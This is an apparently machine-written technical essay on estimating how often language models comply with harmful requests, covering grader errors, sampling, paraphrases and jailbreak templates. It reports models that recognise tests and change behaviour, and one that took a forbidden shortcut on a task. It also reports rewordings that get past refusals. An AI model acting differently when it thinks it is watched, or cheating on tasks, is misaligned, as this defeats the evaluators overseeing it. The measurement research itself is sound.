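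In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain that people often wrongly credit them with setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They say the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget, and they call the idea of one limit for all systems "absurd". They also acknowledge that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test harness (the software that runs the tests) and the oracle (whatever decides whether each answer is correct).

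A harness for refusal tests could record a network error as a refusal, or cut off responses before the harmful part. Suppose there is a 2% chance that such a fault is hiding every failure. A longer run with no recorded failures will not reduce that 2%. If anything, it should make the tester more suspicious, because a harness with this fault would produce that result every time.

Graders also flag some refusals by mistake. A grader that does this for one refusal in 10,000 will flag about 300 in a test of 3 million prompts, and someone has to check them all before the developer can report that the test found no failures. Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether an answer is correct can take much longer than producing it.

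### When the model changes

A test run with no failures is evidence about the version tested. If the developer then changes the system, even to fix a known failure, the new version may be worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm, since a repair for a rare bug can introduce a common one. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last fix.

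For the reactor system, that would mean repeating the test of 4,602 demands after every fix. Littlewood and Wright argue that this can be too lenient, because a system with unlimited attempts will eventually pass by luck, and a failure early in the first test suggests that the software is poor. They propose taking the earlier failure into account when setting the length of the next test. If the system failed on demand 1,000, the repaired version must handle 5,635 further demands without failure, compared with 2,033 if it failed on the last demand.

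That last number looks too lenient. Littlewood and Wright prefer to base the requirement on a forecast of future failures instead of a bound on the failure rate. When the requirement concerns the next 1,000 demands, a failure on the last demand of the first test leads to a second test of 5,079 demands. Under this rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that the fix made the system worse.

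Updating a language model can change its behavior more widely than fixing a bug changes an ordinary program. Retraining alters the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and this can shift the probability of failure on prompts unrelated to the reason for the update. Zhao argues that reliability claims should apply to a frozen version of the whole service, including its system prompt, sampling settings, filters and the routing of queries between models. A change to any of these can call for a new assessment, as can a change in the users or the grader.

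The old evidence does not become worthless, however. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much of it an assessor can carry over to a new version. Suppose the assessor knows that the old version's failure rate was pA, and is confident to degree c that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the new version fails at the old rate if the assessor is right and fails every time if the assessor is wrong. Its expected failure rate is then at most

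c · pA + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − pA).

If the old failure rate was one in a million and the assessor is 99% sure that the update did not make the model worse, the limit for the updated model is about 1%. Almost all of that 1% comes from the assessor's doubt about the update, however much testing supported the old rate.

A short test of the new version helps a lot, because it would quickly expose a model that always complied. Under another formula in the same paper, 300 clean prompts lower the worst-case expected rate from 1% to about 13 in a million, and 3,700 lower it to about 2 in a million. This is far less testing than the 3 million prompts needed to establish a bound of one in a million from scratch, but the result depends heavily on the assessor's 99% confidence. The developer of a retrained model would have to justify being 99% sure that the average failure rate over D had not risen, even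 though D includes wordings that nobody tried on either version.

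## When do test prompts and graders justify the calculation?

A run of 300 refusals supports a bound of 1% on the failure rate only if the tester drew the prompts independently from D and the model responds to them as it would respond to users. In addition, no one can have used the prompts to train the model or to choose it over other versions, and the grader must catch every failure. Published refusal tests seldom meet all of these conditions. Breaking some of them only raises the bound by an amount the tester can calculate, but breaking others leaves no bound.

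### Test prompts and users' prompts

To support a claim about a deployed model, the tester has to draw the prompts from the operational profile. Benchmark authors do not do this, and usually they are not trying to. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which imitates normal use to estimate how often the system will fail. Most benchmarks of harmful prompts are closer to debug testing.

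*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested models on 159 prompts from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, sending each one both plainly and inside two jailbreak templates. Under the template that forbids apologies and disclaimers, the open-weight model Qwen1.5-MoE gave harmful responses to 46.6% of the requests. That rate is useful for comparing models, but the failure rate in use depends on how many people paste in such a template, which the study did not measure.

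A clean result has the same limitation. Suppose no prompt is more than w times as common in use as in the test. Then

failure rate in use = Σ D_use(x) · p(x) ≤ w · Σ D_test(x) · p(x).

If w is 10, a bound of 1% on the test distribution becomes a bound of 10% in use. If users send some prompts that the tester could never have drawn, no such w exists, and the tester must allow for the model failing on all of them. Suppose 5% of harmful prompts are in languages the test left out. After 300 test prompts with no failures, the failure rate in use could still be as high as 5% + 0.95 · 1%, or about 6%. More testing in the covered languages cannot bring that bound below 5%.

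A tester can deliberately include more hard prompts than users send and still estimate the rate in use by weighting each result by how common such prompts are. Zhao warns that weighting cannot replace observations of the kinds of prompts the test excluded. Weighting also requires knowing how often each kind of prompt occurs, which is hard to find out for harmful requests. Privacy limits what developers can read in their logs, and an automated search for harmful queries may miss the same strange wordings that get past the model. Where the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible sets of frequencies. Reporting the worst result in that range would be the cautious choice.

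### Different users, different failure rates

Zhao's main argument is that reliability belongs to a model together with its users. Let P(r) be how often a group of users makes request r, and K(x | r) how often they choose wording x for it. The average failure rate for that group is

Σ P(r) · K(x | r) · p(x), summed over all requests r and wordings x.

Only the last factor is the same for everyone. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of harmful prompts in English and 4% in another language. A group that uses the other language for 1% of its harmful prompts will see a failure rate of 0.14%. A group that uses it for 90% will see a rate of 3.6%, about 26 times as high.

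The argument applies a little less well to refusal than to Zhao's running example, a customer-support service. Users of that service want it to succeed, but people who send harmful requests change their wording in response to what the model refuses. A profile of requests recorded with an older model may therefore not match the requests its successor receives.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, give a method called HIP-LLM for weighting test results by expected use. They applied it to ordinary tasks, but the weighting would work the same way for refusals. The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. Let θᵢⱼ be the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, Ωᵢⱼ that subdomain's share of the domain's use, and Wᵢ the domain's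 share of all use. The overall success rate is then

p_L = Σᵢ Wᵢ · Σⱼ Ωᵢⱼ · θᵢⱼ.

The reasoning domain in their experiments contained two reading tests, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Simple weighted averages of these scores show how much the mix matters:

| Share of use like RACE-H | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
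|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

The mix hardly matters for Sonnet 4.5, but for GPT-4o it makes the difference between a fairly reliable model and a poor one. (Elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of four models on RACE-H, which does not fit a score of 55.2%, so the numbers are better as an illustration of the method than as a description of GPT-4o.)

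HIP-LLM also lets related subdomains share evidence. They have a common prior with mean μ and strength ν. For given values of these, c successes in N tests lead to an estimated success rate of

(c + μν)/(N + ν).

A tester might have only 20 prompts in one language, all refused, while results in other languages suggest a prior with a mean (μ) of 98% and a weight (ν) of 50 prompts. The estimated refusal rate is then 69/70, or 98.6%. Without the results from other languages, a uniform prior would give 21/22, or 95.5%. Sharing results across languages helps if the model behaves similarly in them, but it can hide a language in which the model is unusually weak. Assessors who can't settle on one prior can enter ranges for μ and ν and get a range of results.

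Choosing the weights is the hard part. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no usage data, so they weighted domains by the size of the benchmark datasets, which gave coding a weight of 14.9% and reasoning 85.1%. They do not suggest doing this for a real deployment.

### When the model recognises the test

Even prompts copied from real use can mislead if the model can distinguish a test from a real conversation, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to the highlights reproduced in the blogger Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In September, OpenAI had added a warning to the GPT-6 Astra card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the evaluation-awareness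 findings into account.

How much this awareness changes what models do is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

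*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly for a different behaviour, cheating on a task. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The author calls these results very tentative, and cheating on a task differs from complying with a harmful request. Still, a tester could easily run the same comparison on harmful prompts.

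Suppose the model recognises a share r of the test prompts and always refuses those, but fails at its normal rate on the rest. Only (1 − r)n prompts then provide any information, and the upper bound becomes

3/((1 − r)n).

With 300 clean prompts and r = 0.9, the bound is 10%. If the model recognises every prompt, there is no bound. A model might instead comply more readily when it recognises a test, because nobody will use the answer, and the ordinary bound would then be too cautious. A tester who has not measured the effect does not know which of these cases applies.

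The deployed system can also differ from the tested one because an operator has changed its configuration. Qwen1.5-MoE sends each token through four of its many "expert" subnetworks. Operators can make it faster by changing one line of configuration in common serving software so that it uses only three. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this, the share of harmful responses under the no-apologies template rose from 46.6% to 65.0%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by less than two percentage points. Two other models became safer under the same kind of change.

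### Many wordings of a few requests

Suppose a test has 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each, or 7,725 prompts. If the model refuses them all and the tester applies the rule of three to the number of prompts, the upper bound on the rate at which it complies is 0.039%. But this calculation treats the responses to different wordings of a request as independent. They probably are not, because a model that explains how to forge a prescription when asked one way is more likely to explain it when asked another way.

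The within-request correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. When failures are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second wording fails given that a first wording of the same request has failed. To see its effect, count each failure as 1 and each refusal as 0, and write σ² for the variance of one outcome. The number of failures among m wordings of a request has variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

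If the wordings were independent, the variance would be only mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size. For 25 wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, so 7,725 prompts provide about as much information as 594 independent ones.

| Within-request correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% bound after no failures |
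|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7,725 | 0.039% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 2,272 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 594 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 25 | 309 | 0.97% |

Using an effective sample size in the rule of three is an approximation, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean test. The approximation works well enough in this example. Suppose every wording of a few vulnerable requests has a 50% chance of failing, and the model never fails on other requests. A vulnerable request would almost certainly fail at least once in 25 wordings, so a clean test means the sample contained none. That puts the share of vulnerable requests at no more than 0.97%. The average failure rate is then at most half of that, or 0.48%, which is close to the 0.51% in the table.

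A tester who sees no failures cannot tell which row of the table applies. Estimating ρ requires checking whether failures fall within the same few requests, and with no failures the formula for the correlation gives 0/0. A single failure hardly helps, since it takes at least two to see whether they share a request. Clustered standard errors, a common correction for related questions, break down here just as the bell-curve interval does.

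A cautious tester can count requests by picking one wording of each at random. This gives 309 prompts, which are independent if the requests are. The model refused all of them, so the bound of 0.97% holds whatever the correlation. The other 7,416 refusals may well mean the true rate is lower, but the test does not show by how much. A tester could take a value of ρ from an older model that did fail, though training on those failures may have changed how the remaining ones cluster.

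The requests may also be related. Someone who writes 309 requests by filling in 20 randomly chosen templates may have closer to 20 independent observations than 309. If a test instead covers all 16 areas of a developer's policy by design and draws requests independently within each, the tester can still count each request as an observation, because the areas were not randomly sampled. A conversation of several turns should normally count as one observation, because each response affects what follows.

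### Using the same prompts twice

The bound assumes that the developer settled on the model before anyone drew the test prompts. If the developer trained on those prompts, the model may have learned to refuse them without becoming any safer on the rest of D. In the extreme case, a filter that blocks only the 300 test prompts will get a perfect score that gives no information about other prompts. Public benchmarks are especially prone to this problem because their text can end up in training data by accident.

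A developer can also adapt a model to a test without training on it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early variant of the model, run without OpenAI's separate biological filters, rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI about this result, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the same task. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. The second result shows that the change worked on this benchmark, but it is weaker evidence about other prompts than a perfect first result would have been, because OpenAI made the change after learning how the model had done. Testing the updated variant on new prompts would show how far the improvement extends.

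Choosing between versions based on their test results can invalidate the bound, even when nobody looks at individual prompts. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each one on its own random set of 300 prompts. Each version has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. If the developer releases such a version and reports an upper bound of 0.99% on its failure rate, the bound is false, because the true rate is 1%.

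The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among the k versions:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05/k, so p ≈ (3 + ln k)/n.

For 20 versions and 300 prompts, the bound rises only from 1% to 2%. The correction is valid even if all the versions are tested on the same prompts. It also remains valid if the developer builds each new version after learning that the last one failed, as long as they learn nothing else. Once they know which prompts the model failed on, they can fit the next version to those prompts, so correcting for the number of versions is no longer enough and they need new prompts.

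SafeStart, a method for restoring the refusals that a model loses when operators drop some of its experts, gives some idea of how much difference new prompts can make. On the 472 prompts that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used to study the problem, it brought harmful compliance to between 2.1 points below and 1.3 points above the original model's. In an analysis they fixed in advance, on 889 other requests, it left compliance 0.6 to 2.6 points above the original. The comparison is rough because the first range covers three ways of dropping experts and the second only one. On the new requests, the method still removed most of the added compliance, but it no longer appeared to restore refusals fully.

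### Missed failures and false alarms

Suppose the grader catches only a share s of true failures. A failure then gets a flag with probability s, so a random prompt leads to a flagged failure with probability s · p. If nothing gets a flag in n tests, the rule of three limits s · p to about 3/n, which gives

p ≤ 3/(ns).

With 300 prompts and a grader that catches half of all failures, the bound is 2% instead of 1%.

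To estimate s, the tester needs responses that people have already identified as failures. A grader that catches all 50 of these may still miss others. If we allow 2.5% error for s and 2.5% for the main test, s could be as low as 93%, and the bound after 300 clean prompts is 1.3%. With only ten known failures, all caught, s could be as low as 69%, and the bound is 1.8%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) handles the same problem with a Bayesian calculation that never treats a grader as perfect just because it made no observed mistakes.

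A model that refuses nearly everything produces few failures on which to test a grader, so testers may have to collect them from weaker models or from successful jailbreaks. Those failures may be more blatant than the tested model's own. A grader that catches 95% of obvious weapon instructions might catch far fewer when the tested model hides them in a story, and testers need to know that lower rate. Using several graders does not solve this because, as Zhao notes, agreement between graders cannot reveal a bias they share.

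Graders also raise false alarms. If f is the chance that the grader flags a refusal by mistake, the expected share of flagged responses is

flagged = s · p + f · (1 − p),

and solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (flagged − f)/(s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds confidence intervals around this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. One of its examples is a grader that misses 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a grader with those error rates were used to check refusals, it would flag 10.6% of responses as failures for a model with a true failure rate of 1%. Almost all of the flags would be false alarms, because refusals far outnumber failures.

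The interval has to include uncertainty about the grader as well as the model. Let a be the number of known failures and b the number of known refusals on which people checked the grader. Lee and colleagues give a variance for the corrected rate that amounts to

[flagged(1 − flagged)/n + p² · s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/b] / (s − f)².

More test prompts shrink only the first term. When p is small, the second term is close to zero, and uncertainty about false alarms dominates. Suppose f is about 1% and s is about 90%. Even with unlimited test prompts, a tester would need people to check the grader on about 1,900 known refusals to estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point.

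For refusal tests, it is often easier to have people review every flagged response. This removes the false alarms, assuming the reviewers are right, and the number of flags is usually manageable. Review can change the result a great deal, as when Moshood and colleagues' reviewers confirmed only 19 of 312 flagged cases. If the reviewers confirm none, the tester can go back to the simple bound of 3/(ns). Lee and colleagues' interval is less suitable here because it relies on a bell-curve approximation and still includes uncertainty about false alarms. If a grader flags none of 300 responses, having correctly classified 50 known failures and 50 known refusals, the interval's upper limit is 2.4%, compared with 1.3% from the direct calculation.

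Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. The rise in harmful responses from Qwen1.5-MoE was 18.4 points when measured with an automated grader and 13.6 points when measured with human labels. Correcting a grader's results does not always help much. In one comparison in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the correction reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, while the study's main rater, itself a language model, found a difference of 7.0. The corrected figure was nearly as far from the main rater's as the uncorrected one.

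Several of these problems can affect the same test, and their effects multiply. For the 7,725 prompts, the naive bound was 0.039%. Counting requests instead of prompts raises it to 0.97%, and allowing for a grader that catches 80% of failures raises it to 1.2%. If the model also recognises half of the prompts as tests and refuses them for that reason, the bound is 2.4%, about 60 times the naive figure.

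## How much does the chance of refusal change with repetition and rewording?

A test that sends each request once, in one wording, doesn't show how the model would respond to the same prompt again or to a reworded version. Repeating a prompt x gives an estimate of its failure probability p(x), and rewording the request shows how much p(x) varies with wording. Researchers have measured both, mostly on small open-weight models.

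### Ten thousand responses to one prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, from five small models at a temperature of 1.0. For comparison, they generated one response to each request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token.

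| Model | Requests that failed under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one failure in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that failed at least once in 10,000 samples, not the failure rate per sample. A prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each sample has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000, so many of these requests may have very low failure probabilities. Even 10,000 samples with no failures would only put an upper bound of 0.03% on a prompt's failure probability.

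The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. Beyond about 1,000 samples, Llama failed on more, which suggests that it has a small chance of failing on each of many requests.

Counts like these depend on the grader. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show a "failure" even if the model never failed. Its error rate on Olmo-3-7B's refusals was lower than that. Only 17.9% of that model's requests had any flag, so false alarms, if spread evenly, came at most about twice in 100,000 responses. The grader may do worse on other models' refusals. It also counts fairly mild help as failure. One response that it scored as harmful warned that making a fake passport is illegal and then gave what the response called general steps.

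### Sampling from a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, and most of the responses are refusals. Angell and colleagues get more information from each response with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then correct their estimate for the alteration.

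Write P(y) for the probability that the tested model gives response y to a prompt, Q(y) for the probability that the altered model gives it, and h(y) for the grader's verdict, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

p(x) = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y), summed over all responses y.

The last sum is an average over responses from the altered model, with each failure weighted by the likelihood ratio P(y)/Q(y).

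Suppose there are only two possible responses, a refusal and one harmful answer. The tested model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the altered model gives it with probability 0.5. Each harmful answer from the altered model then gets a weight of

0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.

If 250 of 500 samples are harmful, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the correct value. If 240 are harmful by chance, the estimate is 0.000096, which is still close. A tester who drew 500 responses from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers, and would need about 5 million responses to match the precision of 500 from the altered model.

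A tester working with a real model does not need to know the failure probability p(x) in advance, although the example used it. The software reports the probability of each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of any particular response under either model. Nobody can list all the harmful responses and add up their probabilities, so the tester estimates the total by sampling responses.

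Angell and colleagues made the altered model by first comparing a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing. Removing part of the activity along that direction makes the model refuse less often. They could also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the altered model write the first few tokens and the original finish the response. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

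The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, far short of the 10,000-fold reduction in the two-outcome example. Real models have a vast number of harmful responses, and the weights vary among them. The method does worst when the altered model seldom produces one kind of failure. Suppose the tested model gives harmful answer A with probability 0.00001 and harmful answer B with probability 0.00009, while the altered model gives A half the time and B once in 10,000. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model will probably contain no B, which makes the estimate about a tenth of the true value. If one B does turn up, its weight of 0.9 makes the estimate about 18 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong with no visible sign of the error.

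Angell and colleagues checked the method against 10,000 direct samples per request, too few to confirm probabilities much below one in 10,000. Even ten failures in 10,000 samples would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also requires the model's weights, so only the developers could use it on Claude or GPT.

### Seeds, temperature and refusals that waver

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, collected fewer responses per prompt but varied the settings. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random draws) at each. A grader labelled each model's 20 responses to a prompt as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had responses with different labels.

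Some of these changes are between refusal and partial compliance. Across the four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label on average, but only 11.4% did so when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. Consistency also depends on the subject. Almost 90% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A model that responds inconsistently to requests for song lyrics may still refuse requests about weapons consistently.

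Raising the temperature made refusals less consistent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. But the rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the responses were less coherent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also found that average failure rates need not rise with temperature. On 90 prompts, the failure rates of three of the four models changed little between temperatures of 0 and 0.8, and the rate for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from about 8% to 3%.

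That 8% mostly reflects Broadwater's broad definition of failure, which includes gibberish. When only harmful content counts as failure, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 1.3% of responses at temperature 0 and Gemma 3n E4B failed in 5.4%, about four times as often. For the same responses, Gemma's failure rate was 11 times GPT-OSS-20B's when inadequate refusals also counted, and 2.5 times when gibberish counted as well.

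Some labels change between runs even at temperature 0, where there are no random draws. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) traces the variation to the way servers process prompts in batches. A different batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then differs too. Only 12% to 58% of responses in that study were identical from run to run, but the label changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and the changes nearly cancelled out.

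The grader can also label identical responses differently. For 154 of Larsen's prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the same text five times at temperature 0, but the grader gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. So at least nine of the model's 81 label changes at that temperature came from the grader.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests five times each to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. No request switched from a safe response to an unsafe one, even though almost all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording. This doesn't really contradict Larsen's study, which used different models and counted a shift from refusal to hedging as a change, whereas Zhou and colleagues looked only for usable harmful content.

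### What extra samples reveal

Repetition has little effect on a well-estimated average. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) collected five responses to each of 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a benchmark built from regulations and company policies, and then a separate set of 150 responses to each prompt.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
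|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, 5 responses per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Average failure rate, 150 responses per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |

Five responses to each of 5,694 prompts make more than 28,000 responses. That is enough to average out most of the randomness, so a developer who only wants the average rate for this list could stop at five per prompt. But five responses per prompt missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B could fail, and about 70% of those on which Gemma could, so finding and fixing the risky prompts would take more responses.

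The larger counts probably include some false alarms. One of the researchers graded 200 responses by hand and found that about a fifth of those the automated grader had called failures were not failures. With 150 responses to a prompt, the grader has 150 chances to make that mistake.

### Rewriting requests without trying to jailbreak

Angell and colleagues next asked Grok-3, a chatbot from xAI, to write 25 plain paraphrases, not jailbreaks, of each StrongREJECT request. It declined to paraphrase four requests on biosecurity grounds, leaving 309. They then estimated each paraphrase's failure probability by importance sampling. The table shows two randomly chosen requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

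| Request | Model | p(x), original | p(x), worst of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability is about two million times as high on the worst rewrite of the xenophobia prompt as on the original. The rewrite replaces "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes" with "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances".

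The exact factor is not very reliable, because 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ is far below what the researchers could check by direct sampling. The increase itself is harder to doubt, because even if the original had failed as often as once in 3,000 tries, the rewrite would still be more than 800 times as likely to fail.

Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours those that came out too high by chance. To check for this, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 new responses to both the original and the worst rewrite, directly from the tested model. For Llama-3.1-8B, 11% of the originals produced at least one failure, compared with 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

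These results show how much the danger varies between wordings, but not that rewriting makes a request more dangerous on average. Even if the original were one of 26 equally typical wordings, the most dangerous of the other 25 would be more dangerous than the original 25 times out of 26.

Some of the rewrites also soften the request. Angell and colleagues judged that Grok-3's paraphrases generally kept the meaning, but two of the ten examples they print seem doubtful to me.

 

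A model that answers a softened rewrite of a harmful request might still refuse the original. For example, one original prompt asks how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, while its rewrite mentions only confronting him and avoiding detection. Another rewrite drops the user's admission that a credit card dispute is a trick.

### Separating rewording from repetition

If a model refuses one wording and complies with another, the difference may be due to the wording or to chance. To tell these apart, Zhou and colleagues tested each of their 370 requests in five forms: the original, a paraphrase made by translating it out of English and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered every form at temperature 0. In the two models that the researchers had tested for repetition, repeating the original request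 produced no new failures, so they could attribute those models' new failures on the other forms to the wording.

Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe response in their original form and an unsafe response in at least one other form. No form consistently caused the most failures. Translating the requests into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's failure rate from 7.6% to 13.5% but roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Asking indirectly lowered DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%.

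Rewording can lower a model's average failure rate while raising its worst-case rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 14.9% of the original prompts and on an average of 10.2% across all five forms, but 27.8% of the requests failed in at least one form. That figure was still 25.9% when counting only rewordings that a grader judged to have kept the request's intent. The researchers cut responses off at 256 tokens, which may have hidden some later failures.

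Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, found a similar concentration of failures in a smaller study. Heverin wrote 25 variants of each of about 65 prompts that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had refused, mostly requests for malicious software and ransom notes. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 4.4% of the variants, and these came from 27.7% of the prompts. If every variant had carried the same independent risk, about 67% of the prompts would have failed at least once. The variants use jailbreak techniques, and some ask only for a high-level description, so these figures are better evidence of how failures cluster than of how often ordinary rewording causes them.

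Rewording can also make a model refuse something harmless. When Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts, the responses to 6% to 18% of them changed from an answer to a refusal. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this inconsistency in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using 2,000 harmless prompts and their paraphrases, about 10,000 prompts in total. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, and computed a "confusion" score from differences in how the model processed them.

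Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals had a confusion score above 0.75, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Much of this gap comes from the choice of threshold, because 0.75 is just above Mistral's average score of 0.74 and well above Qwen's average of 0.67. The score also does not measure how often a paraphrase changes the model's decision. The study supports the claim that two models with the same refusal rate can differ in consistency, but it doesn't show that Mistral is a hundred times less consistent than Qwen, and it did not test harmful requests.

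### Did the request stay the same?

Moshood and colleagues tested much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in their study published in October 2026. Both developers have since released newer models. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that automated graders flagged.

Three reviewers agreed that only 88 of the 312 flagged rewordings kept the original's harmful intent. They judged that 159 did not, and could not settle the other 65. In a sample of 150 rewordings taken without regard to the model's response, 89% had kept the intent. This difference makes sense, because a model is more likely to comply once a rewording has removed the harm. By these figures, a rewording that lost or blurred the intent was roughly 20 times as likely to be flagged as one that kept it. Checking a random sample of rewordings therefore can't replace checking the ones that appear to cause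 failures.

The paper's leading example is debatable because the second prompt is not simply another wording of the first. The original prompt asks for the most offensive slurs the user can use against Black people, and Opus 4.8 refused it. The reworded prompt asks what slurs "will be used" against Asian Americans, and the model listed some in all five runs. The rewording changes the group and replaces a plan to use the slurs with something closer to a question about them. The example may well still reveal an inconsistency in how the model treats different groups.

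The classification affects the study's headline result, that confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine system-card claims the prompts could test. Opus 4.8's only confirmed failure on fairness and bias came from a prompt whose last change swapped the group. If that counts as a new request, the total drops to five. Four of those five contradictions depend on a single response about mental health, because one response can contradict several broadly worded claims. The six-out-of-nine result is therefore a poor measure of how often the models fail.

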